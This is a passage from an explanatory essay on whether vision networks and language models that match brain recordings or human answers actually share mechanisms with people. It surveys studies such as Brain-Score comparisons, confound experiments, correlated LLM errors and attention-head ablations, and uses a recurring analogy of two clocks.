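Scans are noisy and people differ, so even a perfect model couldn't predict everyone's table exactly. Researchers estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, from how well the volunteers' tables predict one another. Networks with random connections accounted for 12 per cent of the variation that a model could explain. Training alone or fitting alone raised this to about 20 per cent, and the two together raised it to 48 per cent. The ceiling itself is low, at a squared correlation of about 0.16, and the networks that were both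 trained and fitted reached 0.08 on average.

After training and fitting, the nine networks differed from one another no more than the volunteers did. Three of them predicted people's brain activity about as well as one person's brain activity predicts other people's. Networks that were deeper or better at recognising objects had no advantage.

Some of the nine networks process pictures by passing activity straight from layer to layer, while others have branches and shortcuts. The brain can't work like all of them where they differ, yet they all got similar scores. A match is likely even when the mechanisms differ, so by Bayes's rule it is weak evidence for any one network's mechanism.

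Fitting can also make one network look like a good model of two areas that respond quite differently. The same nine networks also predicted V1, the first visual area in the cortex, although V1's table of differences is very unlike that of the inferior temporal cortex. The fitting was not arbitrary, because it favoured earlier layers for V1 and later ones for the inferior temporal cortex.

Storrs and colleagues drew a more positive conclusion about the networks' general design. All nine networks have a series of layers in which each unit responds to a limited part of the picture, and these parts grow larger from layer to layer. The researchers suggested that these shared features matter more than the differences between the networks. They may be right, but because all nine networks have these features, the comparison can't show how well a network without them would do.

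### Cats with elephant skin

Bowers and colleagues use Guest and Martin's clocks to argue that matching behaviour does not show a shared mechanism, and then explain how a network could predict brain activity well without working like a brain. In what they call a prediction-based experiment, the pictures vary in shape, colour, texture and much else at once, and the network receives a single score. In a controlled experiment, the researcher changes one feature and sees what difference it makes.

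One of their examples is an experiment by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, who made pictures that combined the shape of one animal with the texture of another. People who see the shape of a cat filled in with elephant skin say it is a cat. Networks often label it by the skin instead. In ordinary photographs, a cat has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network that relies on texture still labels it correctly. The network may also predict how the brain responds to shape, just as the dot predicted boxiness.

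Brain-Score includes a later set of experiments by Geirhos's group, some of which compared photographs with line drawings. But it averages each network's results over all the conditions, which hides the effect the experimenters were looking for.

In 2022 Marin Dujmović, a member of Bowers's team, led a direct test of whether a confound could produce a high similarity score. The team added a small patch of pixels to each photograph, and the patch's position showed what kind of object was pictured. A network trained on these photographs could label them by the patches alone. The team then compared the network's table of differences with one from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of macaque monkeys.

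The researchers could raise or lower the score by choosing where to put the patches. The best arrangement put the patches for two kinds of object far apart if the monkeys' neurons responded very differently to those objects, and close together if the neurons responded similarly. With that arrangement, the network scored as well as networks trained on natural photographs without patches. For a network trained without patches, the position of patches on the test pictures made no difference to the score.

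According to Bowers and colleagues, the linear method was also vulnerable. In results still unpublished in 2023, the patch-trained networks predicted the monkeys' neural activity much better when the pictures contained patches, wherever the patches were.

The experiment by Dujmović's team shows that a network can score highly without recognising objects as a monkey does. The team added the confound deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show that other networks got their scores in the same way. The experiments on texture make that a realistic concern, because the networks in them relied on a different feature from people even though nobody had planted it.

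The brain data were also limited. Brain-Score's rating for the inferior temporal cortex was based on five studies that used three monkeys between them and two very similar sets of pictures. A network's rating could vary greatly between datasets. One network scored 0.783 on one test of V1, ranking in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, ranking outside the top 110.

### Which differences belong in the table?

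Grujičić raises an objection that more data and better pictures wouldn't remove. Similarity analysis needs a formula for how different two responses are, and researchers use several. She argues that two of them, Euclidean distance and correlation, pick out different types of mechanism.

An example with invented numbers shows how the two can disagree. Suppose three units respond to a cat with activities of 1, 2 and 3, to a dog with 2, 4 and 6, and to a car with 1, 3 and 2.

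| Pair | Euclidean distance | Correlation distance (1 − correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 3.74 | 0 |
| Cat and car | 1.41 | 0.5 |

The response to the cat is closer to the response to the car than to the dog by Euclidean distance, but the cat and dog responses are identical by correlation distance, because the dog produces the same pattern at twice the strength. To choose between the formulas, a researcher has to know whether recognising objects depends on the strength of the response or only on its pattern.

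Grujičić argues that nobody has a good basis for choosing between the measures. A network may match the brain on one measure because the two share one type of mechanism, and match it on another because they share a different type. Until researchers know which measure is relevant, the scores can't establish that the network shows how the brain actually recognises objects.

Grujičić accepts that a model can leave out a great deal and still explain a mechanism, as when biologists summarise how cells make proteins as "DNA to RNA to protein". Cao and Yamins think that networks already correspond closely enough to the brain to count as explanations of this abstract kind. Grujičić replies that designers used little theory about the brain when they built the networks, so the networks' solutions hardly narrow down what the brain might be doing. She therefore doubts that current networks show even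 how the brain could recognise objects.

### What defenders of the networks say

The article by Bowers's team appeared with commentaries, many by researchers who compare networks with brains. The team's reply, *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues), quotes the main objections and answers them.

Several commentators defended prediction as a necessary test. Wichmann and colleagues wrote that nobody should trust an explanation that can't predict, although they agreed that prediction alone doesn't provide understanding. Spratling argued that a model of vision must at least be able to process images. Love and Mok accused the critics of wanting to go back to toy models of toy problems.

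The defenders are right that a very poor score is a reason to reject a network, even if a good score isn't a reason to accept it. But Bowers and colleagues object that Brain-Score can't test models that can't process photographs. One such model, JIM, recognises simple line drawings by their parts and how the parts fit together, and it accounts for several findings about human vision that the networks don't.

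Other commentators argued that broad models can be refined. Golan and 14 co-authors described the work as a research programme in which one network's failure leads to a better network and doesn't refute the approach. They pointed out that the discovery that networks rely on texture had already led to improvements. They also thought controlled experiments had their own weakness, because experimenters choose what to test based on their theories and may miss what makes vision difficult in real conditions. They wanted models that could account for both kinds of data.

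Some evidence suggests that refinement works. In 2021 Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on much larger collections, such as the 400 million images used to train a network called CLIP, made errors more like people's, although a substantial gap remained. Bowers and colleagues say they never proposed abandoning neural networks, and they list improving them among the approaches they support. They add that researchers discovered the reliance on texture through controlled experiments, and that no one could have learned what to improve from a score on natural pictures.

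Love and Mok also cited an attempt to go beyond correlation. Sexton and Love recorded brain responses to pictures, converted them with a linear formula and used them to replace the activity in one layer of a network. The rest of the network still recognised objects more often than chance, but its accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to under 10 per cent in one experiment, and from about 58 per cent to under 2 per cent in another. Bowers and colleagues think even this limited success could come from a confound, because the formula might turn the brain's information about shape into the network's information about texture.

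Some controlled experiments do find similarities between networks and human vision. Bowers and colleagues mention one that found networks trained on photographs to be sensitive to many of the outline features that matter in human object recognition. The result surprised them, so they repeated the experiment and got the same result. This is better evidence of a similarity than a high overall score, because the experimenters knew which feature they were testing.

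### Learning signals in the wrong order

The comparisons so far concern networks that have finished learning. In May 2026, Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues at Meta AI and the École Normale Supérieure in Paris asked whether a brain also learns like a network. Their paper, *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images*, tests this for backpropagation, the procedure that trains almost all modern networks. Backpropagation measures the error in a network's output, then works back from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change to each connection would affect the error. These values are called gradients.

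The standard version of backpropagation needs feedback connections that mirror the forward ones, which brains don't seem to have. But other researchers have described a version that a brain could carry out, in which error signals travel back down the visual system as ordinary neural activity. If the brain does this, the gradients should help predict brain recordings, but at later times than the network's forward activity does and in the opposite order, from the highest stage of vision to the lowest.

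Raugel and colleagues mainly used DINOv3, a vision network that learns from unlabelled images. They fitted linear formulas to predict two sets of brain recordings from the network's forward activity and from its gradients. The first set was fMRI data, which show where activity occurs, from eight people who each saw 10,000 scenes. The second came from four people who saw 22,500 images during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity occurs.

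The gradients predicted the brain recordings in DINOv3 and in seven other networks. They also improved on predictions from forward activity alone, mostly in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after a picture appeared. Someone who looked only at these scores could easily have concluded that the brain uses backpropagation.

However, the gradients matched brain areas in the wrong order. For forward activity, the further a brain area was from V1, the deeper the layer that predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.35. For gradients the correlation was −0.27, so areas further from V1 tended to be best predicted by shallower layers. The timing was also wrong. Shallow layers' forward activity matched the brain earlier than deep layers' did, as it should, but the gradients from all the layers matched best at the same time as the last layer's forward activity.

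Raugel and colleagues conclude that networks and brains may represent pictures in similar ways but probably learn to do so by different mechanisms. The negative correlation is weak, and fMRI and MEG can't detect changes at individual connections between neurons, so they might miss a form of backpropagation. The result also leaves open whether networks and brains see in the same way once they have learned, since two clockmakers can adjust their pendulums by different methods and still end up with clocks that work alike.

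### When a good score isn't enough

Storrs's team compared networks of one general type. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, April 2026) compared 47 networks that differed much more in design, training material and task. The brain data came from ten people who watched more than a thousand three-second videos during fMRI.

V-JEPA 2, a family of networks trained on video, had the best overall scores by both methods. Two versions of CLIP, trained to match images with text, did comparably well, as did a network trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of a scene. Some of these networks are transformers, whose units aren't each limited to a small part of the picture, unlike those in all nine of Storrs's networks. For most brain areas, Höfling and colleagues treated several networks as equivalent to the best one because their scores were so close.

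Höfling and colleagues also compared the networks with people. The NeuroAI Turing Test, proposed in 2025, requires a network to resemble a brain as closely as another brain does. With the linear method, the best networks met or exceeded this standard in almost every brain area. The standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because one person's recordings are noisy and so predict another person's poorly. When the researchers used the average of the other nine people instead, the standard was much higher.

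Their own test uses several brain areas together. Activity in one person's V1 predicts some areas of another person's brain well and others badly, and this profile is similar from person to person. A network that works like V1 should therefore have the same profile. The invented scores below show why matching the profile is harder than matching V1 alone.

| Predictor | Score for V1 | Score for a middle area | Score for a high area | Correlation with V1's profile |
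|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Network P | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| Network Q | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.51 | −0.5 |

P and Q are equally good at predicting V1, but Q predicts every other brain area just as well. Q may contain so many features that a formula can combine some of them to predict any area. If so, Q would be a good tool for predicting brain activity but a poor model of V1.

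When Höfling and colleagues applied the test to 19 visual areas, every network matched a brain less closely than one brain matched another. The networks with the highest scores often didn't have the most brainlike profiles. When the researchers kept only the networks that did as well as the best one on both measures, few remained for most areas, and the V-JEPA networks were excluded from most areas.

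Höfling and colleagues conclude that the usual scores may be enough to identify a network that predicts brain activity, but a claim about how the brain computes needs stronger evidence. A profile is harder to match by accident than a single score, but it still consists of correlations, and a confound could in principle affect all of them. Höfling and colleagues therefore also call for causal tests and ask researchers to state which claims a given measure can support.

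## Do language models that answer like people think like people?

Researchers who claim that language models think like people usually have only the answers as evidence, whereas those who compare a vision network with a brain have recordings from inside both. The two-clock example entered the debate about language models through a dispute about grammar.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little speech to work out the grammar of their language from it alone, so they must be born with something that narrows the possibilities. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky’s approach to language*, first circulated in 2023, the psychologist Piantadosi (2024) argues that the success of language models undermines strong claims of this kind. He reasons that the models use language well even though the way they learn is "relatively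 unconstrained", with no rules of grammar built in. He also thinks they are genuine theories of language, because they represent the structure and meaning of sentences.

In *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century*, Kodner, Payne and Heinz (2023) answer Piantadosi with Guest and Martin's two-clock example. They add that birds and jets both fly, but nobody concludes that birds burn jet fuel. Their third example comes from Rosa Cao, who put it to Piantadosi in a public discussion. Two students get the same exam mark, but one understood the material and the other cheated.

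The two-clock example is a stronger objection to Piantadosi's claim that language models are theories of human language than to his argument about innateness. Calling a model a theory of human language implies something about how people work, and showing that it produces the same sentences as people can't establish that. His argument about innateness doesn't need the mechanisms to match. A quartz clock refutes the claim that only a pendulum can keep good time. In the same way, a model that learned grammar without innate rules would refute the claim that no learner could.

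### Ten million words a year

The quartz clock is a fair counterexample only if it works under the same conditions as the other clock, and language models learn from far more data than children do. Kodner and colleagues put a child's input at no more than about ten million tokens a year (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 300 billion tokens. A child would need about 30,000 years to hear that much, yet three-year-olds already produce mostly grammatical sentences. Chomsky's argument was about learning from little data, so a model that needs ten thousand times as much as a three-year-old has heard doesn't refute it.

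Piantadosi accepts that current models need enormous amounts of text, but expects that methods for training them on very small datasets "will inevitably improve". Kodner and colleagues doubt this because the field has progressed by using more data. They also think that success on small datasets would support their side because, according to learning theory, no method can learn every possible kind of pattern from limited data in a limited time, so a fast learner must ignore most of the possibilities from the start. They cite an experiment in which several types of network learned from a few examples that fitted both a rule based on hierarchical structure and one based on linear order. Some types learned the first rule and others the second, so the networks had biases that nobody had deliberately given them.

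That is a good reply to anyone who thinks neural networks are blank slates. But it gives less support to Chomsky's position, because a general bias towards hierarchical patterns is much weaker than innate knowledge of grammar. Part of the disagreement is over how specific a bias must be to count as innate grammar.

Some researchers have already trained models on amounts of text closer to a child's and reported good results on tests of grammar. A common test gives the model two versions of a sentence, and the model passes if it assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. One sentence begins "A niece of most senators hasn't", where the verb has to agree with "niece" and not with the nearer noun "senators". The designers meant this to show whether a model uses the structure of the sentence. Kodner and colleagues found that in two-thirds of the test's items on agreement, no other noun came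 between subject and verb. In the rest, the verb always agreed with the first noun. Like the cheating student in Cao's example, a model that followed the rule "agree with the first noun" would get full marks, but it would go wrong on "Near the senators, a niece has fallen".

Kodner and colleagues claim only that the test can't rule out this shortcut, not that they have shown the models using it. They give an example from another field where a shortcut is easier to see. Networks that answered multiple-choice questions about pictures got 65.7 per cent right. When researchers withheld the picture and the question, leaving only the four possible answers, the networks still got 52.9 per cent right, about twice what guessing would give.

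Mistakes may be more informative. Children learning English often say "feeled" for "felt", applying the regular rule where it doesn't belong. They almost never make the opposite mistake, such as saying "wang" for "winged" by analogy with "sang". Errors like "feeled" make up 5 to 10 per cent of what children produce in the relevant studies, and errors like "wang" about 0.2 per cent in English. Kodner and colleagues report that networks trained to form past tenses, including recent and very accurate ones, don't reproduce this imbalance. This is evidence against those networks as models of how children learn, though the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't rule out every possible network.

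*How Linguistics Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Language Models* (2025) takes a position between the two sides. It argues that language models learn real linguistic structure and that linguists take a risk by ignoring them, but it opposes discarding decades of work on the structure of language.

### Learning from human text

Developers train language models on what people write, so agreement between a model and a person has an obvious common source. This is an important difference from birds and jets, since engineers didn't make jets by training them on birds.

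In rough outline, training gives the model the beginning of a text, such as "The glass fell on the tiles and", and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the word the writer actually used, and the training procedure adjusts the model's connections to make such penalties smaller.

Suppose 90 per cent of writers continue with "broke" and the other 10 per cent with "bounced". If the model gives "broke" a probability of p and "bounced" the remainder, its average penalty is

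−0.9 ln p − 0.1 ln(1 − p)

This comes to about 0.69 if p is 0.5, 0.47 if p is 0.99 and 0.33 if p is 0.9, its minimum. The model does best when its probabilities equal the frequencies in human writing. The formula does not depend on why people write "broke". They may have pictured the fall, remembered a similar accident or repeated a stock phrase.

By Bayes's rule, a match that training selects for in this way is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because training would make the match likely even without one. But training doesn't explain every match equally well. A model that says dropped glasses break could have copied the answer from many texts. A match on something that people do but hardly ever write about would be harder to explain as copying, so it would be stronger evidence.

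### Wrong in the same way

Language models also agree with one another, even when they are wrong. On a question with four options, two models that each chose a wrong answer at random would choose the same one a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports much higher rates for some pairs. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which seems to be based on the other, gave the same answer on 97 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. For a Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly stated connection, the figure was 99.87 per cent. More accurate models tended to agree more in their errors.

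Later work has found the same thing in other subjects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model, even though at least one model had the right answer for 98.4 per cent of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from different companies made forecasts on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

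Shared errors are usually better evidence of a shared mechanism than shared successes, but only if the errors couldn't have come from a common source. If two clocks on a mantelpiece are both ten minutes slow, they may have the same fault, or their owner may have set both by a slow church clock. Language models have similar designs, but developers also train them on much of the same text, and some questions have tempting wrong answers. We can't tell from the rates of agreement how much each of these contributes to the shared errors.

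Some experiments compare people with a dozen or more language models. If the models all learned from similar text, twelve that agree with people don't count as twelve independent pieces of evidence.

### Jam as a treat

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, looked for a difference between people and models that a simple count of choices would miss. They started from a theory in economics about why people buy expensive jam in a farm shop and cheap jam in a convenience store. On this theory, the setting first makes the shopper see the purchase either as a treat or as a practical errand. A shopper who sees it as a treat then gives more weight to quality and less to price. She buys the better jam if

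(weight on quality × extra quality) − (weight on price × extra price) > 0

The farm shop could also produce the same choices if it made every expensive product more attractive by a fixed amount, without changing the weights. In the invented numbers below, the better jam has an extra price of 4, and each score is the left-hand side of the formula plus any fixed bonus.

| How the shopper decides | Score if extra quality is 3 | Score if extra quality is 4 | Effect of one more unit of quality |
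|---|---|---|---|
| As an errand, both weights 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| As a treat, weight on quality doubled | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| As a treat, fixed bonus of 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

When the extra quality is 3, both kinds of treat shopper buy the better jam and the errand shopper doesn't. To tell the treat shoppers apart, an experimenter has to vary the quality and see how much the score changes.

Sun and colleagues had 12 language models make about 140,000 choices between a standard and a premium product. They used five kinds of cue, each with one version that suggested a treat and another that suggested an errand. One cue said that the buyer had recently earned a small reward. To measure how sensitive each model was to price and quality, they raised the premium price in steps up to double and made small changes to the product descriptions.

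Every model chose the premium product more often when the cue suggested a treat, on average more than twice as often. The models also seemed to sort purchases into kinds, as the theory predicts. When the researchers put eight other purchases before an ordinary question, the models chose the premium product 49 per cent of the time if all eight were errands and 74 per cent of the time if all eight were treats.

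The weights on price and quality usually didn't both change as they do in people. The researchers could measure them in ten models, across 50 combinations of model and cue. In only 26 per cent of these did the model become both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. In 62 per cent just one of the two moved in the human direction, and in 12 per cent neither did. If each sensitivity had gone up or down at random, both would still have moved in the human direction in a quarter of the combinations.

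Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. They add that even a complete match in behaviour would not have shown that the mechanisms were the same. Their first conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because they took their predictions about people from the theory and earlier studies rather than asking people the same questions. If shoppers don't reweigh price and quality in this way either, the models' failure to do so doesn't distinguish them from people.

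### Evenings that drag

Illusions about time are an odd test for a language model, which has never lived through an evening. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) turned five of these illusions into pairs of short stories. The events in each pair last equally long. In one pair, Emily spends an evening at home either busy with chores or watching a ceiling fan spin. The researchers asked 60 people and 14 models which evening felt longer for Emily. They also asked which story felt longer to read, because research on very short intervals suggests that a few busy seconds seem longer than a few empty ones.

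People showed the expected illusion in seven of the ten conditions, which combined five illusions with two kinds of question. The models leaned the same way in all seven. They were also more consistent, choosing the expected story an average of 17 percentage points more often than people did. For the illusion in Emily's story, people chose the empty interval in 70 per cent of their answers about the character, and the models chose it in 84 per cent of theirs.

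A common source in human writing would explain the direction of the effect, since people often write that time drags when there is nothing to do. It could also explain why the effect is stronger in the models. If 70 per cent of people think the empty evening felt longer, a model trained on what people write might give that answer a probability of 0.7. If it always outputs its most probable answer, it will choose the empty evening every time. Bao and Srikumar similarly suggest that a model reflects the majority instead of answering like one person picked from the group. They also mention that careless answers may have weakened the effect in people.

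The researchers tried to rule out simpler explanations. Removing words that gave away the expected answer left three of the illusions largely unchanged, weakened the one about familiar tasks and had mixed effects on the one about busy and empty intervals. One model mentioned psychological research or theories in its written reasoning in 38.6 per cent of cases, but the model was no more likely to choose the expected story in those cases than in the others.

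The match tells us little about whether models have anything like a human sense of time, partly because the people only read about Emily's evening and didn't live through it. They too may have answered from general beliefs about when time drags. Models and people might then both draw on a store of beliefs about time, but Bao and Srikumar couldn't check this because they studied only outputs and written reasoning.

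### Which objects are wudsy?

A match between a model's behaviour and people's can carry more weight if a rival theory predicts people's behaviour less well than the model does. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) made such a comparison in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, using an experiment that Piantadosi and colleagues had run on people in 2016. Participants see a few coloured shapes at a time and have to work out which ones a made-up adjective such as "wudsy" describes. After each set they learn the right answers. The rule might be "blue or small", or involve the other objects in the set, as in "the only blue one".

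The best existing account of how people do this was symbolic. It supposes that the mind has basic logical operations such as "and", "or" and "not", combines them into candidate rules and updates the probability of each rule with every new example. A language model has no such list of operations built in. Loo and colleagues gave the task to several models, with the objects described in words, and the best did about as well as people. By the last quarter of the objects, Google's Gemma 7B was right 84.0 per cent of the time and people 83.5 per cent.

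They then asked GPT-4 to state its rule after each set. When the true rule was "not a circle", it answered "triangle or rectangle". The two rules pick out the same objects in this experiment, which used only three shapes, but a star would fit only "not a circle". On the 34 simpler rules, GPT-4 sorted the objects about as accurately as people, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one only 44 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the symbolic model. On the 78 rules that involved other objects, GPT-4's final rule was never equivalent. It tended to string together features of earlier examples, which sometimes worked well. For "the only blue circle", it gave "small blue circle", which fitted 98 per cent of the answers it had seen.

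Nobody knows which kind of rule people use, because participants gave only vague replies when earlier researchers asked them. Loo and colleagues therefore compared the course of learning in people and models, object by object. They adjusted Gemma 7B to reproduce people's answers on one set of examples and tested it on another. This version accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in people's answers, more than the symbolic model did. A version adjusted to give correct answers learned the rules well but accounted for only 57.6 per cent.

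An 84.8 per cent match would mean little by itself, because the researchers had trained the model to match human answers. Comparing it with the symbolic model is fairer, since that model's settings had also been fitted to human answers. The training also carried over to 20 rules the language model hadn't trained on, so it hadn't just memorised how people respond to each rule. It hardly carried over to two other rules, about whether an object had the most common or the least common colour. Those rules needed a new kind of concept.

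Loo and colleagues conclude that the language model differs from the symbolic one and captures something about people that the symbolic one misses. The language model might have different basic operations, a different way of choosing between rules, or both, but they call their evidence on this inconclusive. They suggest looking inside the model for the answer.

### Coffee, stew and disabled attention heads

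In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, a study of everyday cause and effect, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) looked inside the models as well as at their answers. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems with two possible answers. One read, "The coffee is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The coffee gets", and the choices were "warmer" and "colder". The coffee isn't on the stove, so it gets colder, and 79 per cent of people chose that answer. When the researchers replaced "coffee" with "stew", fewer than 1 per cent gave that answer.

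Someone who reasoned only from where things are would answer both questions the same way. Studdiford and Lupyan think people often rely instead on pattern matching, in which the whole content of a situation brings a familiar outcome to mind. People got 71 per cent of the original problems right, and people in a second group tended to repeat their own mistakes when they saw a problem again, so the errors weren't just lapses of attention. Models did badly on much the same kinds of problem. Gemma 4 12B matched people best, with a correlation of 0.89 between its accuracy and theirs across types of problem.

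The results so far show only matching behaviour. To find out what produced it, the researchers examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one word to another. They started with a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali" and changed it in two ways. Replacing "North" with "South" changes the structure of the situation and the right answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" changes only the content and leaves the right answer the same. They then estimated how much the model's preference between the two answers would shift if one head behaved as it did for the altered sentence and everything else stayed the same. Some heads responded more to changes in structure, and others more to changes in content.

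Next they disabled heads by setting each head's output to zero. Disabling the content-sensitive heads quickly made Gemma's answers less like people's. Disabling the structure-sensitive heads did less harm than disabling the same number of heads at random. The pattern held across 15 models taken together, and again on a new set of problems in which only an irrelevant word changed, as with the coffee and the stew.

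This study goes further than the other three because the researchers changed the models and observed the effect. That gives them good evidence that the models' humanlike answers depend on heads that respond to content. The interpretation is still uncertain, because the content-sensitive heads tend to sit in earlier layers, which later layers build on, so disabling them may do more general damage than disabling heads picked at random. Disabling them also made the models less accurate, as general damage would.

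For people, however, the evidence is still behavioural. Studdiford and Lupyan say that they can't directly probe human representations, but they use the phrase "shared mechanisms" in their subtitle and conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching. If two clocks slow down on the same hot days and someone traces the fault in one to its pendulum rod, she has learned why that clock slows down. The other probably has a pendulum too if it came from the same workshop. But a language model learns from people's writing, which could pass on a habit of expecting stew to get warm without passing on whatever produces that habit in people.

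The answers about coffee and stew are evidence about people, whatever happens inside a language model. They rule out the idea that people answer purely from the abstract structure of the situation. They don't establish that people are pattern matching, because a participant might have a good mental model of kitchens and assume that anyone who turns on a stove near some stew is about to heat it. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that people may be able to reason abstractly, and that someone who makes such a mistake can step back and recognise it.

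The most accurate models in the study, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2, got 90 and 87 per cent of the problems right. They matched human answers less closely because they avoided mistakes that people made. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't look inside these models, so they don't know whether the models reason more abstractly or are just better at matching patterns.

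## What would show that two systems share a mechanism?

Disturbing the two clocks on the mantelpiece is a better test of whether they work alike than comparing the times they show, because clocks that agree in ordinary conditions may respond differently when those conditions change.

### Disturbing the clocks

Suppose someone takes both clocks to the Moon and puts them in a warm cabin full of air, so that only gravity changes. The Moon's gravity is about 1.62 metres per second squared, compared with 9.81 on Earth. A pendulum's swing time is proportional to 1/√g, so each swing takes longer by a factor of

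√(9.81 / 1.62) ≈ 2.46

In an hour, the pendulum clock registers only 60 / 2.46 ≈ 24 minutes, if its driving weight, which is also lighter there, can still keep the pendulum swinging. The quartz clock registers the full hour.

Back on Earth, someone lengthens the pendulum by 1 per cent. Swing time is proportional to √L, so each swing takes √1.01 ≈ 1.005 times as long. In a day of 86,400 seconds, the clock now counts only

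86,400 / √1.01 ≈ 85,971 seconds

It loses 429 seconds, or about seven minutes a day.

A strong magnet beside the case can stop the quartz clock's hands, because the rotor that drives them is a small magnet. A pendulum clock made of brass and wood keeps going.

If a disturbance makes the two clocks behave differently, they differ in some part that it affects. Taking them to the Moon shows that they keep time differently, and holding a magnet near them shows that they drive their hands differently.

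Two clocks may respond to a disturbance in the same way and still be different inside. A hammer blow, for example, would stop almost any clock. A wind-up alarm clock would keep time on the Moon, as the quartz clock does, because a spring and a balance wheel set its pace. Their agreement shows only that neither relies on gravity to keep time. But if two sealed clocks on the Moon both registered 24 minutes in an hour, they would very probably both contain pendulums, because few other mechanisms would slow down by exactly that much.

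### Five kinds of test

The same reasoning applies to brains and networks. The table ranks five kinds of test, roughly from the weakest evidence of a shared mechanism to the strongest.

| Test | What happens to the two clocks | Why a match could still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions | Only the pendulum clock slows down on the Moon | Different mechanisms may ignore the same change |
| Patterns of error | The pendulum clock gains in the cold and loses in the heat; a typical quartz clock loses slightly in both | The errors may have a common source |
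| Time taken | Both clocks tick once a second | Someone may have built one to keep pace with the other |
| Damage to parts | Taking out the battery stops only the quartz clock | Many mechanisms fail alike when they lose an essential part |
| Matched interventions | Slowing either clock's beat by the same fraction makes it lose the same time | The match holds only at the grain the experimenter chose |

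The order is rough, since an unusual shared error can be better evidence than the effects of crude damage. The first three tests only require observing behaviour, so researchers can use them on people. Damage to a part of the brain usually comes from illness or injury, and the researcher can't choose where it happens.

A comparison of errors has to allow for chance. If two systems each get 90 per cent of questions right and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent, so they will succeed or fail together 82 per cent of the time. Only agreement above that level suggests that the same questions are hard for both.

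Damaging a part shows that it matters, but a matched intervention can also show what it does. For example, an engineer could replace the quartz crystal with one that vibrates 32,605 times a second instead of 32,768. The quartz clock would then lose about seven minutes a day, like the clock with the longer pendulum. The two clocks share a causal structure if we describe each only as a beat, a count and a display, because interventions on corresponding parts have corresponding effects. They don't share one if we also describe what makes the beat, because nothing in the quartz clock responds to gravity as a pendulum does.

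### What a test lets a system show

A difference in behaviour can mislead too. While the magnet holds the rotor still, the quartz clock's hands don't move, but its crystal keeps vibrating and its counter still sends one pulse a second. Someone who watched only the hands would wrongly conclude that the clock could no longer keep time.

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers make this mistake when they compare people with machines. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is how it behaves on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew the distinction to explain why fluent speakers misspeak or get lost in long sentences. They know the grammar, but their memory and attention are limited.

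Psychologists who study infants and animals routinely allow for such limits. Babies may drop their toys because they have poor control of their hands, not because they know nothing about gravity. When researchers showed babies objects that either rested on a surface or floated unsupported, the babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar.

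Firestone suggests three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. The first is to give the machine human limits. A network receives the exact digital file of an image, while a person sees it on a screen through imperfect eyes. This makes adversarial images, like the altered panda that a network labels a gibbon, weaker evidence of a profound difference between human and machine vision than some researchers took them to be. When Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the images had to be changed more to fool them. A cat that the networks now called a dog had visibly doglike features, and people who saw it briefly tended to call it a dog too.

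The second approach is to give people the same limits as the machine. Some networks confidently label patterns that look meaningless to people, calling one a crossword puzzle, for example. But a network has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer "grey stripes on a swirling background". When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similar list, people chose the network's label more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* re-analyses those results with a different statistical approach and still finds agreement above chance.

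The third is to adapt the task to each system. People can recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a certain point. Networks' accuracy fell gradually on the same patches, which suggested that they recognise objects differently. But researchers had chosen those patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped sharply too. The sharp drop therefore no longer distinguished people from networks, although they still relied on different features.

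Guest and Martin complained that researchers are too willing to explain away networks' failures. A researcher who blames the test should have to show that a fairer one removes the difference. Firestone accepts that some differences remain. Kim and colleagues trained nine vision networks to judge abstract shapes. The networks easily learned whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but did little or no better than guessing at whether two shapes were the same. People find this easy, and they had the same two possible answers as the networks. Firestone therefore considers it a real difference in ability, at least for networks of that type.

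Assumptions about human performance need checking too. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns that critics often judge machines against an inflated picture of human competence. Firestone points out that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly get a low behavioural score on Brain-Score, which ranks networks by how brainlike they are.

### Swapping an intermediate result

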